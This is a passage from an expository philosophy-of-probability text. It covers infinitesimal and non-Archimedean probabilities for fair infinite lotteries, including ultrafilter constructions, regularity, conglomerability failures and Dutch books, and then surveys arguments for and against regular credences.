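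The probability of the set of even tickets depends on the ultrafilter. If U contains the even numbers, the set of even tickets and the set of odd tickets each have probability exactly 1/2. If U contains the odd numbers, the even set has probability (1 − 1/α)/2 and the odd set (1 + 1/α)/2, a difference equal to the probability of one ticket. Wenmackers and Horsten find this unsurprising, since any finite lottery with an odd number of tickets, numbered from 1, has one more odd ticket than even tickets.

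The same thing happens with other divisors. The multiples of 3 have probability 1/3, (1 − 1/α)/3 or (1 − 2/α)/3, depending on whether α leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2018), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, make all these values exact by picking an ultrafilter that contains the set of factorials. Then α is a multiple of every natural number m, and each remainder on division by m has probability exactly 1/m. In earlier work, Wenmackers and Horsten saw no convincing reason to impose such conditions.

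### Why every possible event gets a positive value

The function P is defined on every set of tickets, because every set has a sequence of shares and every sequence represents a hyperreal. It gives ℕ the value 1. If A and B are disjoint, the share of A ∪ B is the sum of their shares at every n, so P is finitely additive.

It is also regular. If A is not empty, it contains some ticket k. At every position n ≥ k, A has at least one member among tickets 1 to n, so its share is at least 1/n. U contains the set of these positions because that set leaves out only finitely many positions, so P(A) ≥ 1/α > 0. The proof uses only the fact that U is free, so every free ultrafilter gives a regular probability.

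Since every possible event has positive probability, the ratio P(A ∩ B)/P(B) is defined for every possible B. For example, the probability that the winner is 4, given that it is 4 or 9, is (1/α)/(2/α) = 1/2. Natural density leaves this conditional probability undefined.

### How much the ultrafilter matters

If a set A has natural density L, the choice of free ultrafilter changes P(A) by at most an infinitesimal. The shares of A converge to L, so for each m they lie within 1/m of L at all but finitely many positions. P(A) is therefore within 1/m of L for every m, whichever free ultrafilter we use.

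A set without a natural density can get very different values. Let A contain the numbers above 2! and up to 3! (3 to 6), above 4! and up to 5! (25 to 120), above 6! and up to 7! (721 to 5040), and so on. At n = 3!, 5!, 7!, …, the latest block alone covers all but 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, … of the first n numbers. At n = 4!, 6!, 8!, …, all members of A so far lie within the first 1/4, 1/6, 1/8, … of the first n numbers.

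Every infinite set belongs to some free ultrafilter. If U contains {3!, 5!, 7!, …}, then P(A) is infinitely close to 1, and if U contains {4!, 6!, 8!, …}, then P(A) is infinitesimal. Both ultrafilters contain the set of all factorials, so the condition that settled the remainders does not determine P(A). Two agents can therefore agree that every ticket has probability 1/α, and that each remainder on division by m has probability 1/m, while one is almost certain that the winner is in A and the other is almost certain that it is not.

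Wenmackers and Horsten wrote that changing the ultrafilter changes the probabilities only by infinitesimals. This is true for sets with a natural density but not for sets like A. In her later survey, Wenmackers says that the possible values for some sets range from an infinitesimal to 1 minus an infinitesimal, and suggests using the width of this range to measure how pathological a set is.

### Back to a real-valued probability

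Rounding each P(A) to its standard part gives a real-valued probability on all sets of tickets. This probability is finitely additive because rounding preserves finite sums. It equals the limit of the shares along U, and it extends natural density to every set.

After rounding, the function is no longer regular, because every infinitesimal value becomes 0. Benci and colleagues prefer the hyperreal version but regard de Finetti's real-valued, finitely additive treatment of the lottery as equally valid, and they present the standard part as the link between the two. The large disagreements over sets like A remain after rounding, so they do not come from infinitesimals. Anyone who extends natural density to all sets along an ultrafilter has to deal with them.

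### Non-Archimedean probability

The lottery on ℕ relies on the order of the tickets, because the construction uses the initial segments {1, …, n}. The outcomes of an infinite series of coin tosses cannot even be listed in such an order. Non-Archimedean probability, or NAP, is a theory for any set Ω of outcomes. Its axioms, in the version of Benci and colleagues, amount to the following:

1. P gives every subset of Ω a value in an ordered number system that contains the real numbers.
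2. P(A) is never negative, and P(A) = 1 only if A = Ω, which does have the value 1.
3. P is finitely additive.
4. For every non-empty finite set λ of outcomes, P(A|λ) is a real number, and P(A) is a generalised limit of these numbers over all the finite sets. This limit exists for every real-valued function on the finite sets, and it preserves sums and products.

Regularity follows from the second and third axioms. If P(A) = 0, then the complement of A has probability 1, so the complement is Ω and A is empty.

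The fourth axiom replaces countable additivity but resembles it. Benci and colleagues prove that, given Kolmogorov's other axioms, countable additivity holds exactly when P(A) is the ordinary limit of P(A|Ωₙ) for every event A and every sequence of events Ω₁ ⊆ Ω₂ ⊆ Ω₃ ⊆ … whose union is Ω. In both theories, then, the probability of A is a limit of its probabilities conditional on subsets of Ω, but NAP uses finite subsets and a limit that always exists.

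This axiom also excludes some natural credences. For any two outcomes ω and τ, the probability of ω given that one of them occurs must be a real number. By regularity, that number lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the ratio of the two outcomes' probabilities is also real, and neither can be infinitely more probable than the other. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, ticket 1 wins, and if it lands tails, the winner is drawn in the fair lottery on ℕ. Ticket 1 then has a probability of about 1/2, and every other ticket has an infinitesimal probability. These values satisfy the first three axioms but not the fourth. A coin with an infinitesimal bias, which Wenmackers gives as the simplest case of an infinitely small difference in probability, also violates the fourth axiom. So NAP does not allow every regular probability with hyperreal values.

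### Finite sets in place of initial segments

To build a NAP function, we replace the lottery's sequences, which have one real number for each n, with assignments of one real number to each finite non-empty subset λ of Ω. The ultrafilter U now consists of collections of these subsets, and two assignments represent the same hyperreal when they agree on a collection in U. If all outcomes are equally likely, P(A) is the hyperreal represented by assigning the share |A ∩ λ|/|λ| to each λ. The lottery on ℕ is the special case in which U contains the collection of initial segments.

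A free ultrafilter is no longer enough to guarantee regularity. Some free ultrafilters contain the collection of sets {2}, {2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and so on. Ticket 1 is in none of these sets, so its share of each is 0 and P gives it probability 0.

The remedy is a fine ultrafilter. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten 2018) defines an ultrafilter U as fine if, for every outcome ω, the collection of finite sets that contain ω belongs to U. Such ultrafilters exist because any finite number of these collections have a member in common, namely the set {ω₁, …, ωₖ} for the collections given by ω₁, …, ωₖ. The collections therefore generate a filter, which the ultrafilter lemma extends to an ultrafilter.

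P is regular. If A contains the outcome ω, then in every finite set λ that contains ω, the share of A is at least 1/|λ| > 0. By fineness the collection of these sets is in U, so P(A) > 0. Any two outcomes ω and τ are also equally probable, because each has the share 1/|λ| in every λ that contains both, and the collection of such λ is in U.

For an unfair process, one gives each outcome ω a positive real weight w(ω) and replaces the share of A in λ by the weight of A ∩ λ divided by the weight of λ. For example, suppose ticket n in a lottery has weight 1/2ⁿ and the sets λ are initial segments. The first n tickets have total weight 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so ticket 1 has probability (1/2)/(1 − 1/2^α). This exceeds 1/2 by an infinitesimal, because every finite set of tickets weighs less than 1.

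Benci and colleagues also describe a fair lottery on all the rational numbers. Countable additivity rules this lottery out, just as it rules out the one on ℕ. For n = 1!, 2!, 3!, …, they use the finite set of all fractions p/n from −n to n, where p is a whole number. This set has 2n² + 1 members, of which n are positive whole numbers. The probability that a positive whole number wins is therefore α/(2α² + 1), where α is again the numerosity of ℕ. Given that the winner is at least 0 and below 1, the probability that it is below 1/3 is exactly 1/3, because n is a multiple of 3 for all but the first two of these sets.

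### Making the coin fair

For a coin tossed forever, Ω is the set of all infinite sequences of heads and tails. Any fine ultrafilter gives every sequence the same infinitesimal probability, but the first toss need not be fair. Every finite set of sequences can be enlarged, by adding sequences that begin with heads, to a finite set in which at least 99% begin with heads. Some fine ultrafilter therefore contains the collection of all such 99% sets, and it gives heads on the first toss a probability of at least 0.99.

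The probability that the first toss lands heads is 1/2 if U also contains the collection of finite sets that are closed under changing the first toss. Whenever such a set contains a sequence, it also contains the sequence that differs from it only in the first toss. Its members therefore form pairs in which one sequence begins with heads and the other with tails, so exactly half of them begin with heads.

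For later tosses, U must contain, for each n, the collection of finite sets that are closed under every change to the first n tosses. Then each possible result of the first n tosses has probability exactly 1/2ⁿ. These conditions are compatible with fineness because we can add to any finite set of sequences every variant that differs from a member only in the first n tosses. The enlarged set is still finite, with at most 2ⁿ times as many members. Benci and colleagues build such sets by putting every possible string of n tosses in front of each member of a finite set of sequences.

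They add that every event with an ordinary probability then gets a value infinitely close to it. That requires a further condition. The event that only finitely many tosses land heads contains countably many sequences, so its ordinary probability is 0. But any finite set that is closed under changes to the first n tosses can be enlarged by adding all the sequences in which every toss after the M-th is tails, with M at least n. The enlarged set is still closed under those changes, and if M is large enough, more than 99% of its members have only finitely many heads. So some ultrafilter meets all the conditions above and gives this event a probability of at least 0.99.

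To prevent this, U must also contain, for every event E with an ordinary probability p and every natural number m, the collection of finite sets whose share of members in E is within 1/m of p. This is possible too, because for any finite list of such events, a large random sample of sequences, together with their variants over the first n tosses, will almost certainly have shares close to the events' ordinary probabilities. The extra condition makes the hyperreal probabilities agree with the standard ones up to an infinitesimal, but it has to be taken from the standard theory, since it does not follow from treating all the sequences equally.

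### Counting on a hyperfinite set

A second approach, which Bernstein and Wattenberg used for the dart in 1969, starts from a hyperfinite set of points and assigns probabilities by counting. If the dart can hit only the n equally spaced points 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n, each has probability 1/n. Now let N be an infinite hypernatural number, and replace these points with 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N − 1)/N. This grid is hyperfinite, each point has the infinitesimal probability 1/N, and the probabilities of internal sets of grid points obey the first-order laws of finite counting.

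The grid leaves out most of the points the dart can hit. If N is a multiple of every natural number, the grid contains every rational number from 0 up to but not including 1. But whatever N is, the grid contains no irrational number such as 1/√2, because no fraction of natural numbers equals 1/√2 and, by transfer, no fraction of hypernatural numbers does either.

Bernstein and Wattenberg use a hyperfinite set F of hyperreal points in the interval that includes every real point. F can include all the real points, which are uncountable, because a hyperfinite set can be uncountable when viewed from outside the nonstandard model. The probability of a set A of real points is the share of F that lies in ∗A, or |∗A ∩ F|/|F|. Each real point has probability 1/|F|, so every non-empty A has positive probability and the measure is regular. They also choose F so that the probability of any set that has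 a length is infinitely close to that length.

Further conditions on F improve the match. Bottazzi and Katz (2020), in *Internality, Transfer, and Infinitesimal Modeling of Infinite Processes*, describe a hyperfinite set for a pointer that spins and stops anywhere on a circle. The set gives exactly equal probabilities to any two arcs of the same length, provided each arc includes its first endpoint and excludes its last. Single points still have equal infinitesimal probabilities.

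This approach is closely related to NAP. The finite sets λ that serve as positions in the construction of a NAP function are also sets of outcomes. If we assign to each position λ the set λ itself, the resulting family of finite sets determines a hyperfinite set, just as {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, … determines {1, …, α}. When U is fine, this hyperfinite set contains every outcome in Ω. Bottazzi and Katz use this set to show that a NAP function with equal weights is always a counting measure on a hyperfinite set, restricted to events of the form ∗A. For the lottery on ℕ, P(A) is the share of {1, …, α} that lies in ∗A.

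Wenmackers and Horsten compare the lottery on ℕ with a lottery on {1, …, α}, where α is an infinite hypernatural number, and conclude that they are different problems. In the second lottery, ticket α might win, or ticket α − 3, and the probability that the winner is at most m is m/α, an infinitesimal, for every natural number m. The event that the winner is a natural number is certain in the first lottery but has no probability in the second, because ℕ is an external subset of {1, …, α}. One therefore cannot condition on that event to recover the first lottery.

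The counting measure on the hyperfinite set is internal, so transfer applies to it. The NAP function and Bernstein and Wattenberg's function are external because both are defined on all sets of ordinary outcomes. Bottazzi and Katz regard transfer as the main advantage of hyperreals over other number systems with infinitesimals, and prefer to work with the internal measure. But the agent who wonders which natural number will win has credences about sets of natural numbers, and only the external function gives these directly.

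### Nelson's finite theory

In 1977 the American mathematician Edward Nelson published Internal Set Theory, which has internal sets but no external ones. It adds the word "standard" to ordinary set theory, with axioms that govern its use. Infinitesimals are then members of the ordinary real line: the positive numbers smaller than every standard positive number. Any theorem of the theory that can be stated without the word "standard" can already be proved in ordinary set theory.

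Nelson applied this way of thinking to probability in a 1987 book, which Wenmackers credits with the first axiomatic theory of probability with infinitesimal values. The set of outcomes is always finite in the sense of the theory, although its size may be a number ν larger than every standard natural number. In a fair lottery with ν tickets, each ticket has the infinitesimal probability 1/ν, and the probability of any set of tickets is the ordinary finite sum of its members' probabilities. All the results of finite probability theory still hold. Bernstein and Wattenberg, by contrast, use the hyperfinite set only to assign values to sets of real points.

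In NAP, the outcomes are the members of an ordinary infinite set such as ℕ, and the probabilities are hyperreal. In Nelson's theory, the outcomes form a set that behaves like a finite one, and subsets of ℕ have no probabilities. Benci and colleagues call the theory elegant but consider this its drawback. A lottery with ν tickets has a last ticket. Someone who wants to know what to believe about a lottery with no last ticket must first choose some ν to stand in for it.

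## Additivity, conglomerability and learning

Finite additivity and the ratio formula for conditional probability carry over from finite lotteries to the hyperreal lottery on ℕ, so an agent can update on any possible evidence, including the news that a particular ticket has won. Countable additivity fails, so she can sometimes predict which way her opinion will change, whatever she learns.

### Why the partial sums have no limit

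Countable additivity equates the probability of an infinite union with the limit of the partial sums. In the hyperreal lottery, the partial sums for tickets 1, 2, 3, … are 1/α, 2/α, 3/α, …. A bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit, its least upper bound. This sequence has upper bounds, such as 1/2, but no least one. If b is an upper bound, then b is at least (n + 1)/α for every n, so b − 1/α is at least n/α for every n and is therefore a smaller upper bound.

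The same thing happens when the lottery is not fair. If ticket n has weight 1/2ⁿ, the partial sums are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …, up to an infinitesimal correction. These sums converge to 1 in the real numbers but have no limit in the hyperreals. Consecutive sums differ by more than 1/α, so we can again subtract 1/α from any upper bound to get a smaller one. Wenmackers concludes that hyperreal-valued probabilities are compatible with countable additivity only when the set of outcomes is finite.

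Georg Cantor thought that facts like these ruled out infinitesimals. In a philosophical companion to their paper on NAP, Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers reconstruct his argument. The multiples ε, 2ε, 3ε, … of an infinitesimal ε are bounded, so they should have a least upper bound. That bound would itself be infinitesimal, and so would the result of any longer transfinite addition, so no number of infinitesimals could add up to a finite quantity. Ernst Zermelo replied that the argument shows only that the least upper bound does not exist. An advocate of infinitesimal credences therefore needs some other way to add infinitely many of them.

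### Perfect additivity

Skyrms thought the demand for regularity rested on an intuition he traced back to Zeno and Aristotle, that a whole of positive size should not consist entirely of parts of size zero. He called the corresponding principle ultra-additivity, and others call it perfect additivity. It requires the probability of any union of disjoint events to equal the sum of their probabilities, however many events there are. Wenmackers reports that this principle, more than the wish to separate the possible from the impossible, led her to look for a fair probability on ℕ. Real-valued probabilities cannot satisfy the principle. In the dart example, every point in the interval gets probability 0, and no reasonable sum of zeros is 1.

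In NAP, the sum is defined with the same ultrafilter as the probability. Let A be the union of disjoint events Aⱼ, of which there may be uncountably many. A finite set λ of outcomes overlaps only finitely many of the Aⱼ, so the probabilities P(Aⱼ|λ) add up in the usual way to P(A|λ). This gives one real number for each λ, and these numbers represent a hyperreal. Benci and colleagues define that hyperreal as the sum of the probabilities of the Aⱼ. By the fourth axiom of NAP, it equals P(A).

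In the fair lottery, n tickets each have a share of 1/n at position n. The total is 1 at every position, so the sum over all tickets is 1. Countable additivity fails for natural density because we take the limit of each ticket's share, which is 0, before adding the shares.

The proof that NAP satisfies perfect additivity is short because the result follows almost directly from how NAP defines an infinite sum. Unlike in an ordinary infinite series, the terms alone do not determine the sum. In the set discussed earlier, which contains the numbers 3 to 6, 25 to 120, 721 to 5040, and so on, every ticket has probability 1/α, but the sum of these probabilities is infinitely close to 1 for some ultrafilters and infinitesimal for others. An agent who has settled her credence in each ticket cannot use perfect additivity to find her credence in this set, since she has to choose an ultrafilter first,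 and that choice already determines the answer. Perfect additivity therefore constrains her much less than countable additivity constrains someone with real-valued credences. Regularity is enough to answer Zeno's worry, because a regular probability has no possible parts of size zero.

### Are infinitesimals too small?

In *Infinitesimals are too small for countably infinite fair lotteries*, Pruss (2014) argues that no infinitesimal is large enough to be the probability of a ticket in such a lottery. He had sketched one argument for this in a blog post, *Why infinitesimals are too small to help with infinite lotteries* (2012). If someone told us that each ticket in a three-ticket lottery had probability 1/100, we would reply that this is much too small, since probabilities of 1/3 make sense for a lottery of that size. Similarly, a lottery on ℕ that gives ticket n probability 1/2ⁿ makes perfect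 sense, but the fair lottery gives every one of the same tickets an infinitely smaller probability.

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers reply that comparing the terms does not settle which total is larger, because the two totals come from different kinds of sum. The NAP value is based on finite lotteries. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, each has probability 1/1,000,000, which is less than 1/2ⁿ for tickets 1 to 19 and greater for the other 999,981. As the number of tickets grows, any given ticket eventually becomes more probable in the unfair lottery, but such tickets always make up a tiny fraction of the tickets. So Pruss is right about every ticket, but the fair probabilities still add up to 1 in the NAP sense. This will not reassure someone who already distrusts that sum because it depends on the ultrafilter.

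Pruss's other argument uses an infinite hypernatural number M that is much smaller than α. A fair lottery on {1, …, M} should give each ticket probability 1/M, which is much more than 1/α. But {1, …, M} contains every natural number and many other numbers, so the larger lottery gives each ticket a better chance.

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers answer that the two values belong to different theories. The value 1/M comes from counting inside the hyperreal number system, and that method gives the set ℕ no probability, so it offers no comparison. NAP applies to {1, …, M} if one repeats the ultrafilter construction, and it then gives each ticket less than 1/α. This removes the contradiction, but a lottery with M tickets by the internal count then no longer gives each ticket 1/M, the value that the laws of finite lotteries would lead one to expect.

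### An infinite series of bets

The best-known argument for countable additivity uses a series of bets. Suppose that an agent's credence that any given ticket will win is 0 or infinitesimal. For each n, a bookmaker offers her 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars for a bet that pays 1 dollar if ticket n wins. She values each bet at no more than an infinitesimal fraction of a dollar, which is less than any positive real price, so each sale looks like a clear gain to her. If she sells them all, she collects 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2 dollar. But one ticket is certain to win, and she must then pay out 1 dollar, so she loses 50 cents whichever ticket wins.

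Nobody needs unlimited funds for this, since she collects 50 cents in all and only one bet pays out. But the argument depends on the assumption that someone willing to accept each of infinitely many bets should be willing to accept all of them together. This follows from finite additivity when there are finitely many bets. If she sells only the first N bets, she collects 1/2 − 1/2ᴺ⁺¹ dollars and has a probability of at most N/α of paying out a dollar, so the package is favorable to her, as each bet is. Finite additivity does not justify the same step for infinitely many bets, and assuming it there amounts to assuming something close to countable additivity for the values of bets.

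The agent can see that the complete package costs her 50 cents, and can refuse it. But selling one more bet always looks better than stopping, so there is no best number to sell, and selling all of them is worse than selling none. If the offers arrive one at a time, at shorter and shorter intervals, she never has a reason to turn down the next one considered by itself.

Perfect additivity gives the right value for the package. At position n there are n tickets, and the expected profits on the n bets add up to (1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹) − 1. The hyperreal sum is therefore −1/2 − 1/2^(α+1), a loss of just over 50 cents. Yet the expected profit on the kth bet is 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1/α, which is positive for every k. A sum of this kind can therefore be negative even though every term is positive, and a person who judges the bets one by one can't tell from their individual values that the package loses money.

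### Two draws from the lottery

The next difficulty arises even without infinitely many transactions. A partition divides the set of outcomes into disjoint events, called its cells. A probability is conglomerable over a partition if, for every event A and any bounds a and b, whenever P(A|B) lies between a and b for every cell B, so does P(A). Informally, if an agent knows that her credence in A will be at least 99% whichever cell she learns to be true, it should be at least 99% now.

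Finite additivity guarantees this for a partition with finitely many cells, because P(A) is then an average of the values P(A|B), weighted by the probabilities of the cells. Countable additivity extends the guarantee to countable partitions, where it can otherwise fail.

Suppose someone draws two natural numbers, first X and then Y, from a fair lottery on ℕ. We can obtain hyperreal probabilities for the pair by using the finite sets of all pairs of numbers from 1 to n. Let A be the event that X is larger than Y.

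- **Given X = m:** Y has to be one of the m − 1 smaller numbers, so the probability of A is (m − 1)/α. This is 0 or infinitesimal for every m.
- **Given Y = k:** X has to avoid the numbers 1 to k, so the probability of A is 1 − k/α. This is infinitely close to 1 for every k.

If P were conglomerable over the partition by the value of X, then P(A) could be at most 1/100. If it were conglomerable over the partition by the value of Y, then P(A) would have to be at least 99/100. No number satisfies both conditions, so conglomerability fails for at least one of the partitions. In this construction, n of the n² pairs have equal members and X is larger in half of the rest, so P(A) = (1 − 1/α)/2. This is just under 1/2, so conglomerability fails for both partitions.

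The agent who gives each ticket credence 0 has the same problem. The ratio formula doesn't define her credences conditional on X = m, but if she regards the draws as independent, she will still have credence 0 that Y is one of the m − 1 smaller numbers. Wenmackers notes that neither de Finetti's finitely additive theory nor NAP is conglomerable over countable partitions.

This failure can cost the agent money in two trades. Before the draw, a bet that pays 1 dollar if X is larger is worth almost exactly 50 cents to her, so she buys it for 49 cents. Whatever value of X she then sees, the bet seems almost worthless to her, and she sells it back for 1 cent. She has lost 48 cents, and she could have foreseen it. To avoid the loss, she has to refuse one of the two trades, though each looks favourable by her credences at the time.

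A blog post by Pruss (2015), which credits the observation to the philosopher Paul Bartha, describes a longer series. An agent receives a hundred tickets from the fair lottery, one after another. Each time, she is almost certain that the next number will be larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller. But a hundred different numbers in random order go down 49.5 times on average, so she expects at the outset that about half of her 99 predictions will be wrong.

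### A coin and two lotteries

In *Infinite lotteries and infinitesimal probabilities*, Pruss (2012) adapts a construction by Lester Dubins to show how the failure affects learning. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result. If it landed tails, he runs a fair lottery on ℕ. If it landed heads, he runs a lottery that gives ticket n probability 1/2ⁿ. He announces the winning ticket, and an agent who knows the setup updates her credence that the coin landed heads.

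Suppose that ticket n has won. By Bayes' theorem,

P(heads | n) = (1/2 · 1/2ⁿ) / (1/2 · 1/2ⁿ + 1/2 · 1/α) = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ/α).

Since 2ⁿ/α is infinitesimal for every natural number n, this is infinitely close to 1. If her credence in each ticket of the fair lottery is 0, the value is exactly 1. So any announcement makes her almost certain that the coin landed heads. The same would happen with a biased coin, even if her initial credence in heads were one in a million.

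Every step in this reasoning is correct. Each ticket is infinitely more probable in the biased lottery than in the fair one, so drawing any ticket is overwhelming evidence for the biased lottery. But when the coin lands tails, which happens half the time, the evidence is certain to mislead her. The organiser could have made her almost certain of tails instead by swapping the roles of heads and tails.

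She therefore has a reason to avoid free information. Suppose that after the announcement she may stake 99 dollars on heads to win 1 dollar. She knows she will accept, because she will then be almost certain of heads. But she now thinks the bet is equally likely to lose 99 dollars or win 1, so its expected value is −49 dollars. She would now pay almost 49 dollars not to hear the result. An agent with countably additive credences would never pay to avoid learning which cell of a countable partition is true, provided she only uses the information to choose between options.

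NAP cannot represent the credences in this example, because its fourth axiom does not let one outcome be infinitely more probable than another. This is a weak defence of NAP, because Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers want a theory that can represent any conceptually possible probabilistic situation, and someone who accepts the fair lottery on ℕ has no obvious reason to deny that we could toss a coin to decide whether to run it.

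Pruss concludes that probability theory has a limited role in epistemology. He thinks it works well for questions such as whether a drug reduces the risk of cancer, but much less well for questions such as why the universe obeys laws, which involve infinite sets of possibilities with no natural measure.

### The failure without numbers

In 2018 the philosopher Nicholas DiBella showed that the problem in these examples is not specific to hyperreal numbers. As Wenmackers reports, he proved that countable conglomerability already fails for non-Archimedean comparative rankings, which order events by likelihood without assigning them numbers. Roughly, a ranking is non-Archimedean if some possible event ranks so low that no finite number of equally likely alternatives would add up to certainty. Any numerical theory that reproduces such a ranking has the same failure.

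The two draws show why numerical credences are not essential. Given X = m, only m − 1 of the equally likely tickets would make Y smaller, while infinitely many would make it larger. So given any value of X, the agent ranks "Y is larger" above "X is larger", and given any value of Y, she ranks them the other way round. If a ranking that holds given every cell of a partition had to hold overall, each event would be more likely than the other.

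DiBella suggests that non-conglomerability is therefore not a good criticism of non-Archimedean theories in particular. His result does show that the hyperreals are not the source of the problem, since replacing them with another number system, or with no numbers at all, would not remove it. But it does not show that an agent with such a ranking is rational. Someone who thinks rationality requires conglomerability can use the same theorem to argue against the ranking, and so against anyone who ranks heads forever above the impossible event and below every event of probability 1/n.

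That critic needs to explain why countable partitions matter so much, because standard probability theory is not conglomerable over all uncountable partitions. DiBella makes a similar point about countable additivity in a later paper, *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*. He shows that a comparative version of the argument against the fair lottery on ℕ also counts against a much wider class of fair infinite lotteries, including uniform distributions over a continuous range. He concludes that the lottery on ℕ is no more problematic than these other lotteries. If so, those who accept a fair dart throw over a continuous range should not dismiss a fair lottery on ℕ as incoherent.

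For someone who also wants regular credences, the two cases are directly connected. Suppose all points on the dart's interval have the same infinitesimal probability. Then, for any infinite list of these points, the agent's credences about which one the dart hits, given that it hits one of them, are those of a fair lottery on ℕ. The standard theory gives the whole list probability 0, so the ratio formula leaves these conditional credences undefined and no fair lottery arises.

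### Learning in Nelson's theory

Nelson's theory avoids the failures above because it treats every set of outcomes as finite, so P(A) is the weighted average of the values P(A|B) for every partition it recognises. Suppose that X and Y are drawn from the numbers 1 to ν, where ν is unlimited, meaning larger than every standard natural number. Given X = m, the probability that X > Y is (m − 1)/ν. This rises from 0 to almost 1 as m goes from 1 to ν, so it is no longer close to 0 for every m.

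Learning also works in the coin example, where the agent is misled only with infinitesimal probability. Given that ticket n wins, the probability of heads is about 1/(1 + 2ⁿ/ν). If the biased lottery took place, the winner is almost certainly a standard number, and the agent becomes almost certain of heads. If the fair lottery took place, the winner is almost certainly far above log₂ ν, where 2ⁿ/ν is infinite, and she becomes almost certain of tails. This does not help an agent who is certain that the winner is a standard natural number.

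*Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger 2022) uses Nelson's theory to respond to an objection to a standard theorem about learning. Consider an agent with countably additive credences who observes an endless series of coin tosses. By the theorem, for any proposition about the series, she must have credence 1 that her credence in it will converge to the truth, approaching 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Gordon Belot objected in 2013 that this forces her to be immodest, since no finite number of tosses can confirm or refute some propositions, such as that the series eventually becomes constant. The theorem does not cover agents whose credences are merely finitely additive, but Huttegger wants an answer that leaves standard probability theory in place.

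He considers a series of ν tosses, with ν again unlimited. Convergence here means that the agent's credence is infinitely close to the truth value at every unlimited stage, so that for any standard margin of error there is a standard number of tosses after which she stays within it. He proves that her credence in a proposition converges to the truth almost surely if and only if unlimited evidence adds practically nothing to what she already knows about the proposition. Otherwise, the probability that her credence fails to converge is not infinitesimal.

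For example, if the agent regards the coin as fair and the tosses as independent, her credence that the last toss, toss ν, lands heads is 1/2 after every earlier toss, including the unlimited ones just before the end. She is certain that this credence will not converge to the truth. But Huttegger finds it plausible that limited evidence can settle, as closely as one likes, whether the long-run frequency of heads is 1/2. The agent can therefore be confident about some propositions and modest about others.

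The example shows how an idealised long series can contain facts that no ordinary amount of observation would reveal. It does not refute the standard theorem, which still holds in Nelson's theory, and it has no exact counterpart in Belot's endless series, which has no last toss. Huttegger also proves that the agent can almost surely expect her credence to be of limited fluctuation, which means that it changes by a noticeable amount only a limited number of times. In the example it changes only once, at toss ν.

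## Four arguments that rational credence must be regular

Adopting infinitesimal credences means giving up countable additivity and conglomerability, so an agent needs a good reason to do it. The usual reason is regularity, the requirement that only an impossible event gets credence 0. Easwaran collects four arguments for regularity. Lewis gave two of them in 1980, and Skyrms's book of the same year gives those two and a third, about betting, that goes back to Shimony and Kemeny. Writers rarely spell out the fourth, which concerns what the number 0 stands for, but Easwaran suspects that it motivates most defenders of regularity. He rejects all four and keeps real-valued credences.

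### Learning something that had credence 0

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, discusses the credences a reasonable agent would start with, before any evidence about the world. He defines conditional credence as a quotient of two unconditional credences, and he wants an agent to be able to condition on any proposition that is true in at least one possible world. Every such proposition must then have nonzero credence. Lewis expects the objection that there are too many possible worlds for every such proposition to have nonzero credence. He replies that the objection holds only if credences are real numbers, and that many propositions must have infinitesimal credences.

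Easwaran restates the argument for propositions that are possible in his sense, those the agent has not ruled out with certainty:

1. An agent can learn any proposition that is possible for her.
2. On learning B, a rational agent moves her credence in every A to P(A|B).
3. P(A|B) means P(A ∩ B)/P(B), so it is undefined when P(B) = 0.
4. Learning something never leaves all of a rational agent's credences undefined.
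5. Therefore a rational agent does not have credence 0 in any possible proposition.

Skyrms allowed that some changes of belief might need rules other than conditioning, but thought that epistemology, not the mathematics of probability, should determine which ones. Easwaran takes this to mean that exceptions will be unusual, and that enough ordinary learning remains for the argument to work. Richard Jeffrey's alternative to conditioning, in which evidence makes a proposition more probable without making it certain, does not help either, because it also uses P(A|B).

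Easwaran rejects the third premise. We can take conditional credence as basic and require only that P(A|B) · P(B) = P(A ∩ B). When P(B) is positive, this gives the usual ratio. When P(B) = 0, both sides are 0 whatever P(A|B) is, so the agent can have a sensible credence in A given B. For example, she can have credence 0 that any particular ticket won the fair lottery and still have credence 1/2 that ticket 4 won, given that the winner was 4 or 9. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi both developed theories of this kind, and Kolmogorov offered a different alternative to the ratio in a later chapter of his 1933 book.

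The ratio definition of conditional probability also causes problems unrelated to learning. Hájek points out that the probability that the dart hit 1/2, given that it hit 1/2, should be 1, but the ratio is undefined. The usual definition of independence, P(A ∩ B) = P(A)P(B), makes any event with probability 0 independent of itself, even though an event is as informative about itself as anything could be. Hájek wants to base both notions on primitive conditional probabilities. A defender of regularity can keep the usual definitions. If the dart has an infinitesimal probability ε of hitting 1/2, the ratio is ε/ε = 1, and the event is not independent of itself because ε ≠ ε².

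She can also cite Myrvold's *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (2014), which reviews the pitfalls of probabilities conditional on propositions with probability 0 and concludes that they are mostly more trouble than they are worth. But if Myrvold is right, we might instead stop expecting to be able to condition on every possible proposition, which is the demand Lewis started from.

Infinitesimals have less of an advantage than they seem to. The ratio (1/α)/(2/α) gives ticket 4 a credence of 1/2, conditional on ticket 4 or 9 winning, because the agent has already given the two tickets the same infinitesimal credence. The other agent makes the same judgment directly, as a conditional credence, so both have to add information that the real values leave out.

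Even if an agent's credences are regular, she may be unable to condition on some possible propositions because she has no credence in them at all. Hájek argues that such gaps can be rational. His examples include sets of points with no defined length and propositions that she believes have no defined chance. Several philosophers add propositions about what she will choose while she is still deciding. NAP gives every set a probability, so it fills the gaps for sets with no defined length, but it does not show that the other gaps should be filled. If she has no credence in G, her credence in G given G should still be 1. The ratio formula cannot provide this value because it requires an unconditional credence in G, but conditional credences can if they are treated as basic.

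### Refusing to be persuaded

Lewis did not want regularity only because it is convenient. He wrote that an agent who starts with an irregular credence function, and learns by conditioning, "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions" however strong the evidence for them. In Easwaran's reconstruction the argument is:

1. If P(A) = 0, then P(A ∩ B) = 0 for every B.
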